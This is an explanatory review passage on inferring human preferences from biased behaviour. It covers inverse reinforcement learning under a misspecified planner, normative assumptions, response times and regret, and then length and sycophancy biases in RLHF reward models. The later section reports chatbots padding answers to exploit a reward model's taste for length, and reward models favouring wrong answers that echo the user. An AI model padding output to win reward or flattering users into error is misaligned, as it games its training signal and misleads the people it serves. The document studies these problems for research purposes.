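To test real behavior, Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them as a group. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed the imitation network with a nearly optimal player in varying proportions and used the mixture as the observer's model. The inferred location became more accurate as the imitation network's share of the mixture increased.

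These results are encouraging, but they come from easy tasks in which the observer knew all but one number in the reward function. The mixtures also moved in a straight line toward the human policy, whereas in practice a researcher might fix one bias and introduce another.

### Which errors are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate consider an observer with unlimited data who assumes the wrong planner and finds a reward function that reproduces the behavior under it. They call the assumed planner robust to an error if the inferred reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality.

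| What the observer gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The form of the noise, if the best action is still the most frequent in every state | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| A bias that makes a worse action the most frequent | No | No |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| What the person believes actions do | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

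A wrong β is harmless here because it only multiplies all the rewards by a constant. With only a few demonstrations, it can still make the observer overconfident or underconfident, which is why fitting β helped real observers. An observer who assumes perfect rationality instead of Boltzmann rationality has no guarantee if the bias model is even slightly wrong.

The second row explains much of why the Boltzmann rule works in practice. If a person takes the best action more often than any other, the observer will learn which action is best for them, even if their mistakes follow almost any pattern. The third row covers the tempted diner, who prefers salad but usually takes cake.

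### Why small errors about discounting matter

Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is a strict test, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct result. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) by measuring the distance between reward functions after removing differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

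If the bias model has even a small error in the person's discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the model is slightly wrong about the person's beliefs about what actions do.

Suppose a training course takes effort worth −90.5 to a worker now and brings a raise worth 100 next year. With a discount factor γ of 0.91, the course is worth −90.5 + 91 = 0.5 to the worker, who takes it 62% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the raise but assumes a γ of 0.90 will infer from the 62% that the effort is worth −89.5. Another employer then offers an immediate bonus worth 90 for the same course. Accepting would leave the worker 0.5 worse off, but an assistant relying on the observer's estimate would recommend it as a gain of 0.5. If the raise were worth 1,000, the same error of 0.01 in γ would shift the inferred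 value of the effort by 10. The error has no fixed limit because the effort and the benefit can both be large and nearly cancel, and the choice depends on the small difference between them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous planner, including the Boltzmann rule, is robust to small errors in the observed policy. This is less serious than it sounds, because the measure of distance between reward functions removes their scale. A person who prefers cake by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers salad by 0.01 takes cake 49.75% of the time. An observer could easily confuse them, and the distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. But an assistant that served the wrong dish would reduce either person's reward by only 0.01 per meal.

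Hong and colleagues can bound the harm from a wrong discount factor, even though Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee exists, because the theorems cover different cases. Shaping leaves behavior unchanged, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and c is zero. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes the reward functions that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward for the same reason, and shaping was not possible in their experiments because only one number was unknown.

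The error that a slightly wrong planner causes in the inferred reward depends on how freely the reward function can vary. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. They also acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee.

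### When biased behavior reveals more than rational behavior

A bias does not always make a person's goals harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with one bias at a time by changing one part of value iteration. For example, changing the transition probabilities produced optimists and pessimists, and changing the discounting produced short-sighted people. Chan et al. then calculated exactly what an observer who knew the bias would learn from the behavior.

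The first tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate reward functions. For every type of bias except one modeled on loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which 30 steps of behavior taught the observer more than 30 steps from a perfectly rational person. Optimists were the most informative. But the researchers picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

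Behavior reveals a goal only if it would have been different under another goal. A rational person who prefers cake always takes it, whether the reward difference is 0.1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so an observer can estimate how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behavior reveals nothing about which candidate reward is true, while Boltzmann-rational behavior identifies it exactly.

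The same pattern appeared in a driving simulation in which a car had to merge into traffic. With four candidate reward functions, an observer who learned nothing would give each a probability of 25%.

| How many steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of a single estimate to the true reward (1 is perfect) | Normalized return from acting on that estimate |
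|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions. The more short-sighted drivers ran off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The difference in return is much smaller than the difference in similarity. This is presumably because differences between reward functions that don't change a good driver's behavior also matter little to an assistant in the same situation, though they could matter a great deal on another road.

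### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

That extra information depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than an observer that ignored the behavior and kept its prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

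An observer can do worse than learning nothing because the scoring penalizes misplaced confidence. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward function. With 64 equally likely candidates, an observer who learns nothing scores 4.2, while one who becomes confident of the wrong candidate and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. Chan and colleagues' observer assumed a β of 10, which treats each choice as strong evidence. A lower β would probably have reduced the harm, so their result is stronger evidence against using the Boltzmann rule with a high β than against the rule itself.

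Chan and colleagues found that a model of the bias didn't have to be exact to be useful. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse, was better than ignoring the person's short-sightedness. These results fit Hong and colleagues' findings. They seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's, but Chan and colleagues averaged over a few dozen candidate rewards instead of looking for the worst one.

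### Reporting a set of rewards

An observer who is unsure of the planner can report every reward function that remains plausible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this using the declared limits on people's losses described earlier. For the person who takes cake 73% of the time, a limit of 0.5 per meal left a range of −0.68 to 1.85 for the reward difference. Suppose a second person with the same tastes takes cake 40% of the time and loses at most 0.2 per meal. That person's behavior is consistent with a range of −0.5 to 0.33, which lies inside the first range and therefore fits both people. An assistant that always serves salad now loses at most 0.33 per meal.

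Adding people never enlarges the set. The paper proves that a new person will shrink it if they do things nobody before them did and their declared limit is low enough. It also proves that no one in the group has to be close to optimal, as long as the group's behavior is varied enough to expose each badly wrong reward function.

However, a declared limit above zero can never rule out indifference or slight preferences in either direction, because a person with such preferences loses little or nothing by any choice. The paper's guarantees limit how much an ideal person would lose if judged by a reward function in the set, but they don't directly limit how much that person would lose if an assistant acted on that reward function. An assistant that picked −0.1 from the range above would serve salad at every meal, just as if it had picked −0.5. The paper therefore adds further rules for choosing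 a reward function from the set.

The limits also have to be right. If the first person actually prefers salad by 1, they lose 0.73 per meal, so a declared limit of 0.5 rules out their true preference. Declaring a limit is easier than modeling a bias in detail, but it is still a normative assumption about how badly someone chooses.

### Rewards defined by the model

Another response is to stop claiming that the inferred reward is what the person wants. If an analyst fixes the reward of an anchor action in each state, exactly one reward function fits the behavior under the Boltzmann rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this the "model-implied reward" and notes that it remains well defined when people don't follow the rule, although it may then differ from their own reward.

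This is a sensible way to summarize behavior, even though it counts habits as benefits. Whether that matters depends on how the summary is used. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study inferred drivers' preferences and used them to simulate lower car taxes combined with higher fuel taxes. It predicted more tax revenue from cars, less carbon dioxide and greater welfare for most citizens. If Denmark made the change, it could check the revenue and emissions predictions against the results. The welfare prediction also depends on whether the inferred preferences match what drivers want. If buyers underestimate future fuel costs, a model that leaves out this bias will infer that they care little about those costs. It may then misjudge how the reform affects them, even if it correctly predicts what they buy.

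### When does a partly learned bias model beat a simple fixed one?

In the cake example, an observer who fixes the bias at zero makes an error equal to the true bias. If the observer instead learns the bias from another task, the error comes from limited data and any change in the bias between tasks. If the observer estimates the bias from 100 choices between the identical yogurts, which gives a standard error of about 0.2, and the bias typically differs by 0.3 between yogurt and cake, the combined error is about 0.36. Learning the bias then reduces the error if the true bias is larger than 0.36 and increases it if the true bias is smaller.

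The case for learning is strongest when a bias is large enough to change which action the person takes most often, because the Boltzmann rule then gets preferences backward. The observer should also know the type of bias, so that only its strength must be learned, and should have some evidence about that strength besides the behavior used to infer the reward. Without such evidence, there is no figure comparable to the 0.36, and the error can be as large as the prior allows.

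If people mostly choose well and their mistakes are scattered, a fixed Boltzmann model with a low β is hard to improve on. In the 2019 gridworlds, it did almost as well as a learned planner on noisy demonstrators. It is also safer when the observer suspects a bias but doesn't know what kind. The low β at least keeps the observer from becoming confident in a wrong reward, whereas a flexible planner trained on the same behavior can fit it perfectly while inferring a reward that is just as wrong.

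## Can evidence other than choices separate goals from biases?

Besides making choices, people say what they expect to happen, hesitate over some decisions, regret others, and tell each other when they have made a mistake. An observer can learn from all of this, but only by assuming how each kind of evidence relates to what the person wants.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe normative assumptions as beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behavior. In a blog post, *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption more practically as anything that favors one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. The assumption can be part of the observer's prior or an extra adjustment after an observation. No behavior can confirm it, so Armstrong treats it as part of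 the definition of a person's reward function, not as a method for discovering one.

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. For example, almost everyone calls anchoring a bias, and almost nobody claims that people like paying prices close to a number they have just heard. But the impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, so people can't reach these judgments from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they don't learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations.

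This is a good argument that people share assumptions, but shared assumptions can still be wrong. They also need not be innate, because the theorem only rules out learning from behavior without labels. A child who hears an adult say "he didn't mean to" gets a label along with the behavior.

### What does Alice want?

An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice can call (match Bob's bet and compare hands) or fold (give up). She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money. She may also want to seduce Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

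| | Wants money | Wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the cards and expects to win | Call | Fold |
| Goes by Bob's confidence and expects to lose | Fold | Call |

Alice calls. That excludes two of the four combinations but leaves both goals possible.

In practice, an observer would watch Alice on other occasions, such as when Bob flirts with her or when she catches sight of his cards. Armstrong agrees in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018) that this would normally settle the question, but only because observers already assume a lot about how people behave when they want money or love. An agent could want Bob and still act exactly like a money-lover in every situation, but nobody would recognize it as human.

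### Stated beliefs

The observer could ask Alice whether she expects to win. Suppose that calling and winning is worth r more to her than folding, and calling and losing is worth r less. If she wants money, r is positive, and if she wants to lose to Bob, it is negative. If p is the probability she gives to winning, then

log-odds of calling = r × (2p − 1)

If she calls 73% of the time in hands like this one, the right-hand side equals 1. Then r is 1.25 if she states a p of 0.9, and −1.25 if she states a p of 0.1. Her choices determine only the product, so we need her stated belief to tell whether she wants to win or lose.

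Economists have the same problem, and Charles Manski argued in "Measuring Expectations" (2004) that because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices, economists should ask people for their expectations as numerical probabilities instead of assuming them. In the tennis study, for example, Andy Murray's serves were optimal only if he badly underestimated his chances of winning. That explanation would have failed if he had estimated them accurately.

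Stated beliefs help only with mistakes that come from false beliefs. A diner who eats cake knowing it will make her feel ill has no false belief to report. People also lie, and *Poker example*, an earlier version of Alice's story, points out that they have strong reasons to mislead others about poker strategy and sexual attraction. The observer could pay Alice for accurate predictions, but this works only if she wants the money more than she wants to keep her secret, and the observer is still trying to find out how much she wants money.

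### Response times

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are close to indifferent. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites experiments in which people used this pattern to judge how strongly others preferred something, including in bargaining games.

Psychologists often describe it with a *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence in favor of cake starts at zero and moves up and down at random, with an average drift of u per second, where u is how much more the person wants cake than salad. The person takes cake when the evidence reaches a, and salad when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a larger a. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use two consequences of this model:

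log-odds of cake = 2 × a × u

(share of cake − share of salad) / average decision time = u / a

Choices therefore give the product of a and u, and adding decision times gives their ratio. With both, the observer can calculate each number. Here are two diners who choose alike:

| | Preference for cake (u) | Caution (a) | Share of cake | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick diner | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
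| Slow diner | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 seconds |

The slow diner wants cake half as much but is twice as cautious. In the Boltzmann rule, β corresponds to 2a, so decision times separate the strength of a preference from the reliability of the choice. This assumes the evidence is equally noisy for both diners. If one person's drift, caution and noise were all twice another's, their choices and decision times would be identical.

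Decision times help most when choices are nearly certain. Suppose a shopper with an a of 1 prefers skipping one product by a margin of 3 and another by a margin of 6. The shopper skips each more than 99.7% of the time, but takes 0.33 seconds to skip the first and 0.17 to skip the second. In simulations using three real-world datasets, Li and colleagues made significantly fewer errors in identifying people's favorite options when they used decision times as well as choices.

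Ignoring differences in caution can undo some of this benefit. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system can't always adapt to a new person's rewards from choices alone, and uses response times to overcome this. But its model assumes everyone has the same caution, a. Under that assumption, the quick diner would seem to want cake four times as much as the slow one, when the true ratio is two.

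Response times can also replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. Suppose a person prefers cake by 1 on 73 days out of 100 and salad by 4 on the other 27. She usually takes cake, but on average she prefers salad by 0.35. A model with symmetric noise would wrongly infer that she prefers cake on average. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that choices reveal the average preference without any assumption about the noise if response times meet a certain condition. Here, the condition for concluding that she prefers cake is that, for every time limit, she chose cake within that limit at least as often as salad. She decides faster on salad days, when her preference is stronger, so a short enough limit includes only salad choices. The condition fails, and the observer can't conclude that she prefers cake.

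None of this separates goals from a steady temptation. If temptation adds b to the drift, then u is the reward difference plus b, and decision times only measure that total more precisely. But decision times can reveal other biases. Suppose a person has no preference, but a habit gives cake a head start, so the evidence starts at 0.46 instead of 0. With an a of 1, this person chooses cake 73% of the time, as the quick diner does, but takes an average of 0.62 seconds to choose cake and 1.24 to choose salad. The quick diner averages 0.92 seconds for either. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in a related way to measure response biases in surveys. However, a person may have a head start because they thought about lunch that morning and settled on cake, so the observer still has to judge whether it is a mistake.

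### Regret and later corrections

Regret here means the ordinary feeling, not lost value. In Armstrong's example, someone randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword or unhappy if they get the phone. An observer who assumes that people express regret truthfully will conclude that this person prefers the sword.

That assumption still allows an absurd planner. The person might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that they always tell the truth. Armstrong suggests letting the person influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, the simplest explanation is a rational planner. A planner that is competent at getting swords but hopeless at lying would produce the same behavior, but it is more complicated. Once the observer trusts one kind of statement, a preference for simplicity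 can rule out planners that it could not rule out alone.

Regret can be added to the cake example. The person takes cake 73% of the time, so the reward difference and the bias add up to 1.0. Suppose that when asked the next morning which dish they would rather have had, they say cake only 38% of the time, and that they are equally reliable in both situations. Then

reward difference + bias in choices = 1.0

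reward difference + bias in answers = −0.5

The new evidence adds an equation, but it also adds an unknown, because guilt or hindsight may distort the answers. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two biases differ by 1.5, so at least one of them isn't zero.

| Assumption | Reward difference | Bias in choices | Bias in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices are unbiased | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
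| The answers are unbiased | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The biases are equal and opposite | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

An assistant should serve cake under the first and last assumptions, and salad under the other.

How much to trust regret depends on the situation. People sometimes misreport their feelings, as when they tell a relative that they love a present and don't. Someone who declines insurance and then has a fire will regret it, even if declining was sensible. "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is better evidence of a mistake, because it concerns the decision and not the outcome. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that some people might regret every choice they make, in which case their regret is no evidence of what they prefer.

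### Choices made under suspect conditions

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). Roughly, they rank cake above salad only if the person never chooses salad when cake is available. If the person chooses cake when it is at eye level but salad when the cake is on a lower shelf, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two unranked.

An observer can rank more options by discarding choices that people made under suspect conditions. Bernheim and Rangel describe American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by cars coming from the right, though nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. The visitors know which side British drivers use, and an observer can check where they looked without first deciding what they want.

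Most cases are harder because the person perceives the options correctly. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong (2017) imagines three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, the usual version, a random number changes how much people will pay. In the second, the seller insults or compliments the buyer first. In the third, the seller does this while the exchange is broadcast to the world. The effect on what people pay could be the same each time, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second. He concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what shouldn't matter. Listing the conditions that make a choice suspect therefore means making normative assumptions.

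Experts can help with parts of that list. A driving instructor knows how ice affects stopping distance, so they can say that a driver braked too late for an icy road. But the instructor has no special knowledge of how much the driver wants to arrive early. Even a textbook case of irrationality requires an assumption about goals. Economists often consider it irrational to make a series of trades that ends where it began and loses money, but a reader of Armstrong's post noted that someone might simply enjoy the trades.

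### Looking inside the decision

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an observer who can read Alice's decision procedure. They write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs call in this hand, but Alice seems to want money if she runs the first and Bob if she runs the second. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out telling the programs apart, because it concerns only what Alice does.

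This works only if the variable names in the program mean what they appear to mean. If the number labeled "chance of winning" in the second program is actually Bob's chance, then that program's goal is money too. Brains have no variable names, so researchers would have to supply the labels.

A commenter on another post by Armstrong, *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, objected that he knows his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong replied that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. The simulation may contain the information, but an observer would still need to know which brain states count as preferring something. Armstrong thinks brain data would reduce the number of labels needed, for example if scientists could identify the part of the brain that produces pleasure.

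He has also suggested starting from judgments that people make within their own mental models, such as "this painting is better than that one", which *Simple and composite partial preferences* calls *partial preferences*. These are a more specific target than a person's whole reward function, but researchers would still have to find them. A reader of the 2018 post on Alice predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do this within ten years.

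### Can a flexible planner explain the statements away?

What people say is also behavior, and the theorem applies even to an observer who knows everything a person would do or say. If a person says "I wish I'd had the salad", a flexible planner can explain this as a habit of saying virtuous things. Asking whether they meant it only produces another statement. Armstrong's 2017 post makes the same objection to training a system on a database of known lies, because somebody has to label the lies, and that person may also be biased or dishonest.

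The post on alien minds illustrates this objection with a story about an alien who studies humans and decides that they are sincere when they speak emotionally in public and insincere when they speak calmly in private. When people calmly explain that she has it backward, she takes their calm as a sign of insincerity and ignores them. They then make the same point emotionally in public, but it sounds forced, and she correctly notes that emotional statements planned in private are unreliable. Her theory becomes more detailed and accurate, and also harder to correct.

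One reader suggested testing her theory on facts that people have a reason to lie about. If private statements about money or past conduct are more accurate than public ones, she has some reason to trust private statements about preferences too. This applies calibration to speech, and it also assumes that accuracy on one subject carries over to another. That assumption can fail, because someone can be honest about their bank balance and still be wrong about what would make them happy.

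Another reader replied that designers have to give a system some labeled examples anyway, and could use these to show it which statements to trust. This is the best answer to the objection, but adding trusted statements to the training data is not enough, because a flexible planner can fit them as one more habit of speech. In the cake example, the designers would have to hold the bias in the morning answers at zero throughout training.

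### How many premises are enough, and who chooses them?

Suppose an observer has 30 measurements of one person, three from each of ten tasks: what the person planned, what they chose and what they said afterward. If each kind of evidence has its own bias that stays the same in every task, there are 13 unknowns: ten reward differences and three biases. The data determine these except for one constant that could belong to either the rewards or the biases, so one premise is enough, such as that what the person said afterward is unbiased. But if every bias changes from task to task, there are 40 unknowns, and the observer needs at least ten premises.

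No one knows how many assumptions are needed for real people. Armstrong's optimistic view is that a few key assumptions and a lot of observation might be enough, but he presents the alien story as a warning that it may take many more assumptions. His discussion of regret also suggests a larger number, because the reliability of regret depends on the situation in complicated ways.

A premise also has to be accurate. If guilt lowers the later answers by 0.5 in every task, an observer who trusts them will infer reward differences that are 0.5 too low. Additional premises can expose such an error, for example the premise that nobody prefers one of two identical yogurts. If the person says much more often than chance would predict that they wish they had taken the other pot, at least one of the premises is wrong.

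Armstrong's 2018 post on Alice proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use to understand each other, which a system could then apply to anyone. A reader objected that this is no easier than learning people's preferences directly. If Ann misjudges what Ben wants, a system that learns from Ann needs a model of her mistakes. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either problem was insoluble. The objection seems right. Shared judgments can still provide premises where nearly everyone agrees, as with anchoring, but they won't settle whether a cautious investor is making a mistake.

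Someone has to choose the premises when people disagree about them. Armstrong expects different people and cultures to resolve such cases very differently. A developer can also make the choice without noticing, since people may favor salad if asked in the morning and cake if asked at dinner. The developer could reasonably rely on experts for the consequences of an action and on the person for how much those consequences matter. The developer could also show people the system's premises. Someone who takes cake at dinner and wishes for salad in the morning could then see both records and tell the assistant which to follow.

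## Does the problem arise when language models are trained on human judgments?

Developers of chatbots choose premises of this kind whenever they decide that part of what people like in an answer is a mistake. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the answer they prefer a higher score. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula,

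log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B = r(A) − r(B)

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

People who compare answers often prefer the longer one. If the reward model learns this preference, the chatbot learns to pad its answers. Many researchers therefore split the score,

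r(answer) = quality(answer) + bias(length of answer)

and train the chatbot on quality alone. The bias term can also depend on formatting, flattery or the individual rater. This is the additive model of cake and salad again, with quality in place of the reward, and people's comparisons again determine only the sum.

### When longer answers are better

Suppose raters add 0.2 to an answer's score for every extra 100 words, whatever the words say. Longer answers also tend to be more complete, and the content of an extra 100 words is worth another 0.4 on average. Scores then rise by an average of 0.6 per 100 words. A method that treats this whole trend as bias subtracts all 0.6, including the 0.4 that reflects more complete content.

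The table shows how adding 100 words to an answer changes its score.

| What the extra 100 words contain | True value | Change in score before correction | Change in score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Content worth 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Content worth 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the middle row, the corrected model prefers the shorter answer even though that answer leaves out something useful. The correction still looks successful by the usual measure, because the corrected scores no longer correlate with length. Subtracting only the true bias of 0.2 would leave a positive correlation.

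The data are more informative here than in the cake example. Content varies among answers of the same length, so a reward model that detected all useful content could learn its value from those answers and estimate that length itself adds only 0.2. Developers would still have to assume that the 0.2 is a bias, since some readers may like an answer that looks thorough. But a method that forces the corrected score to be uncorrelated with length discards the information that separates the value of content from the effect of length.

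### Separate scores for length and quality

An early method, from *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), limited the capacity of the bias model by using a small model to learn the bias and a larger one to learn the true reward.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs whose sum is trained to predict people's choices. Training also pushes one output to correlate with response length and the other not to, and developers then discard the length output. The researchers trained the model on 22,065 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

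The paper acknowledges that learning such a separation without supervision requires built-in assumptions. It assumes that quality doesn't correlate with length, which restricts the reward as well as the bias. In the example above, its method would assign the full 0.6 to length.

Eight college students also compared answers from chatbots trained with and without this method, and preferred the ones trained with it. The researchers matched the chatbots for average length, which makes the comparison fairer but hides the loss at issue. In the table, content worth 0.3 beats padding of the same length by 0.3 both before and after the correction. Comparing equally long answers therefore can't reveal whether the correction has removed value that comes with length. (The instructions also listed brevity among the criteria for a good answer.)

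In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods overcorrect, because people want more detail for some questions than for others. They added a third output that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. The table gives their results on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
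|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Length weight depends on the prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The increase in errors from 19.5% to 45.1% could equally reflect the removal of value or of bias. Bu and colleagues call a comparison "length-sensitive" simply because the rater chose the longer answer, which a rater fooled by padding would also do. Their own model is more flexible than ODIN and learns from the same choices, so it can relearn the bias wherever raters show it.

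They also used GPT-4o, a language model, to compare the resulting chatbots. Theirs beat the uncorrected one in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, with the rest ties, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. This is some evidence that ODIN removed something useful, but a judge biased toward long answers would give similar results.

### Subtracting length after training

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They plot its scores against answer length, fit a smooth curve, and subtract the curve from the scores. The method assumes that answers of different lengths have the same true reward on average, which is false whenever longer answers are better on average. Despite its name, it does not calibrate the scores against known rewards.

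Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Combined with a fixed length penalty, the method also raised scores by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is labeled as better. This result partly tests whether the correction removed value, because accuracy should have fallen if the correction had done more harm than good on those pairs. It can't rule out a loss on pairs where the extra content mattered. Huang and colleagues also report better chatbots, but their main measure, a win rate that uses regression to remove the effect of length, can miss the same loss.

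*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method by generating many answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest corrected score. With all the answers to a set of open-ended prompts pooled, the average correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and in three of them this length bias was stronger than the one they had before the correction. On grade-school math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. In both cases, the correction looked successful when measured by the pooled correlation.

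Later methods mostly restrict the form of the bias or the reward in other ways. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues) uses a small model to fit the curve between length and reward. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation with length of 0.468, compared with 0.533 for a standard reward model. It treats the lower figure as an improvement, but neither figure measures how much of the correlation exists because longer responses are better.

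*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the causes of people's preferences from features that merely accompany them. To test this, the researchers added a sycophantic phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones after people had made their choices, so the phrase could not have influenced those choices. This is a clean test of whether a method removes a spurious feature, but it is unlikely to reveal whether the method also removes something people value, because the added phrase has no value.

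### Calibration on answers known to be right

Researchers can reasonably treat the reward as known in math problems, since a correct answer should score higher than a wrong one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used math problems to calibrate a correction for length. For each problem, they collected a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). An unbiased reward model should score the short and padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

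An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer ones were less likely to, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. This is a loss of value, because padding led the newer models to prefer a wrong answer to a right one more often. It shows that developers can overcorrect for a length preference, but not that they mistook completeness for bias.

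To correct the models, Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that separates padded from short correct answers, and removed it. Average accuracy on a broader benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They count this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed for a drop of up to five points.

They came closer to measuring how much value the method removes when they applied it to confidence. A reward model should prefer an answer labeled "high confidence" only when the answer is correct. They measured the correlation between each model's preferred confidence label and the correctness of its choices, then removed the directions associated with the labels. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where removing half as much left it at 0.35. In the second model, the supposed bias evidently contained useful information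 about correctness.

Agreement with the user gave a similar result. All five reward models sometimes preferred a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, at rates from 24% to 63%. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or introducing some other drawback. These results show that removing an estimated bias can also remove value when the two overlap inside a model, but not how much completeness is lost when correcting for length.

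In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models and other automated judges with people. They rewrote answers to be longer, more flattering, vaguer, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The automated judges disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. Training on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the feature was labeled worse reduced the average disagreement rate to 32.5%.

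This measure counts errors in both directions, including cases where people like the rewritten answer and the model rejects it. The improvement is therefore evidence that the training removed more bias than value on these pairs. But the researchers designed the longer answers to contain padding, so the pairs provide little evidence about how the model treats useful detail. They also didn't fully separate padding from useful detail, since one padded answer about exercise mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would want to know.

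### Is an unusual rater biased?

A bias term can also describe the person doing the rating. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the fact that people use a 0–100 scale differently, so pooling their scores produces an average rater who matches nobody. It estimates an effect for each rater and shrinks it toward the group. In the standard formula, the weight on a rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty about this one. If both are 0.25, the weight is a half. With four times as many ratings, V falls to about 0.06 and the weight rises to 0.8. This combines sharing across people with a prior.

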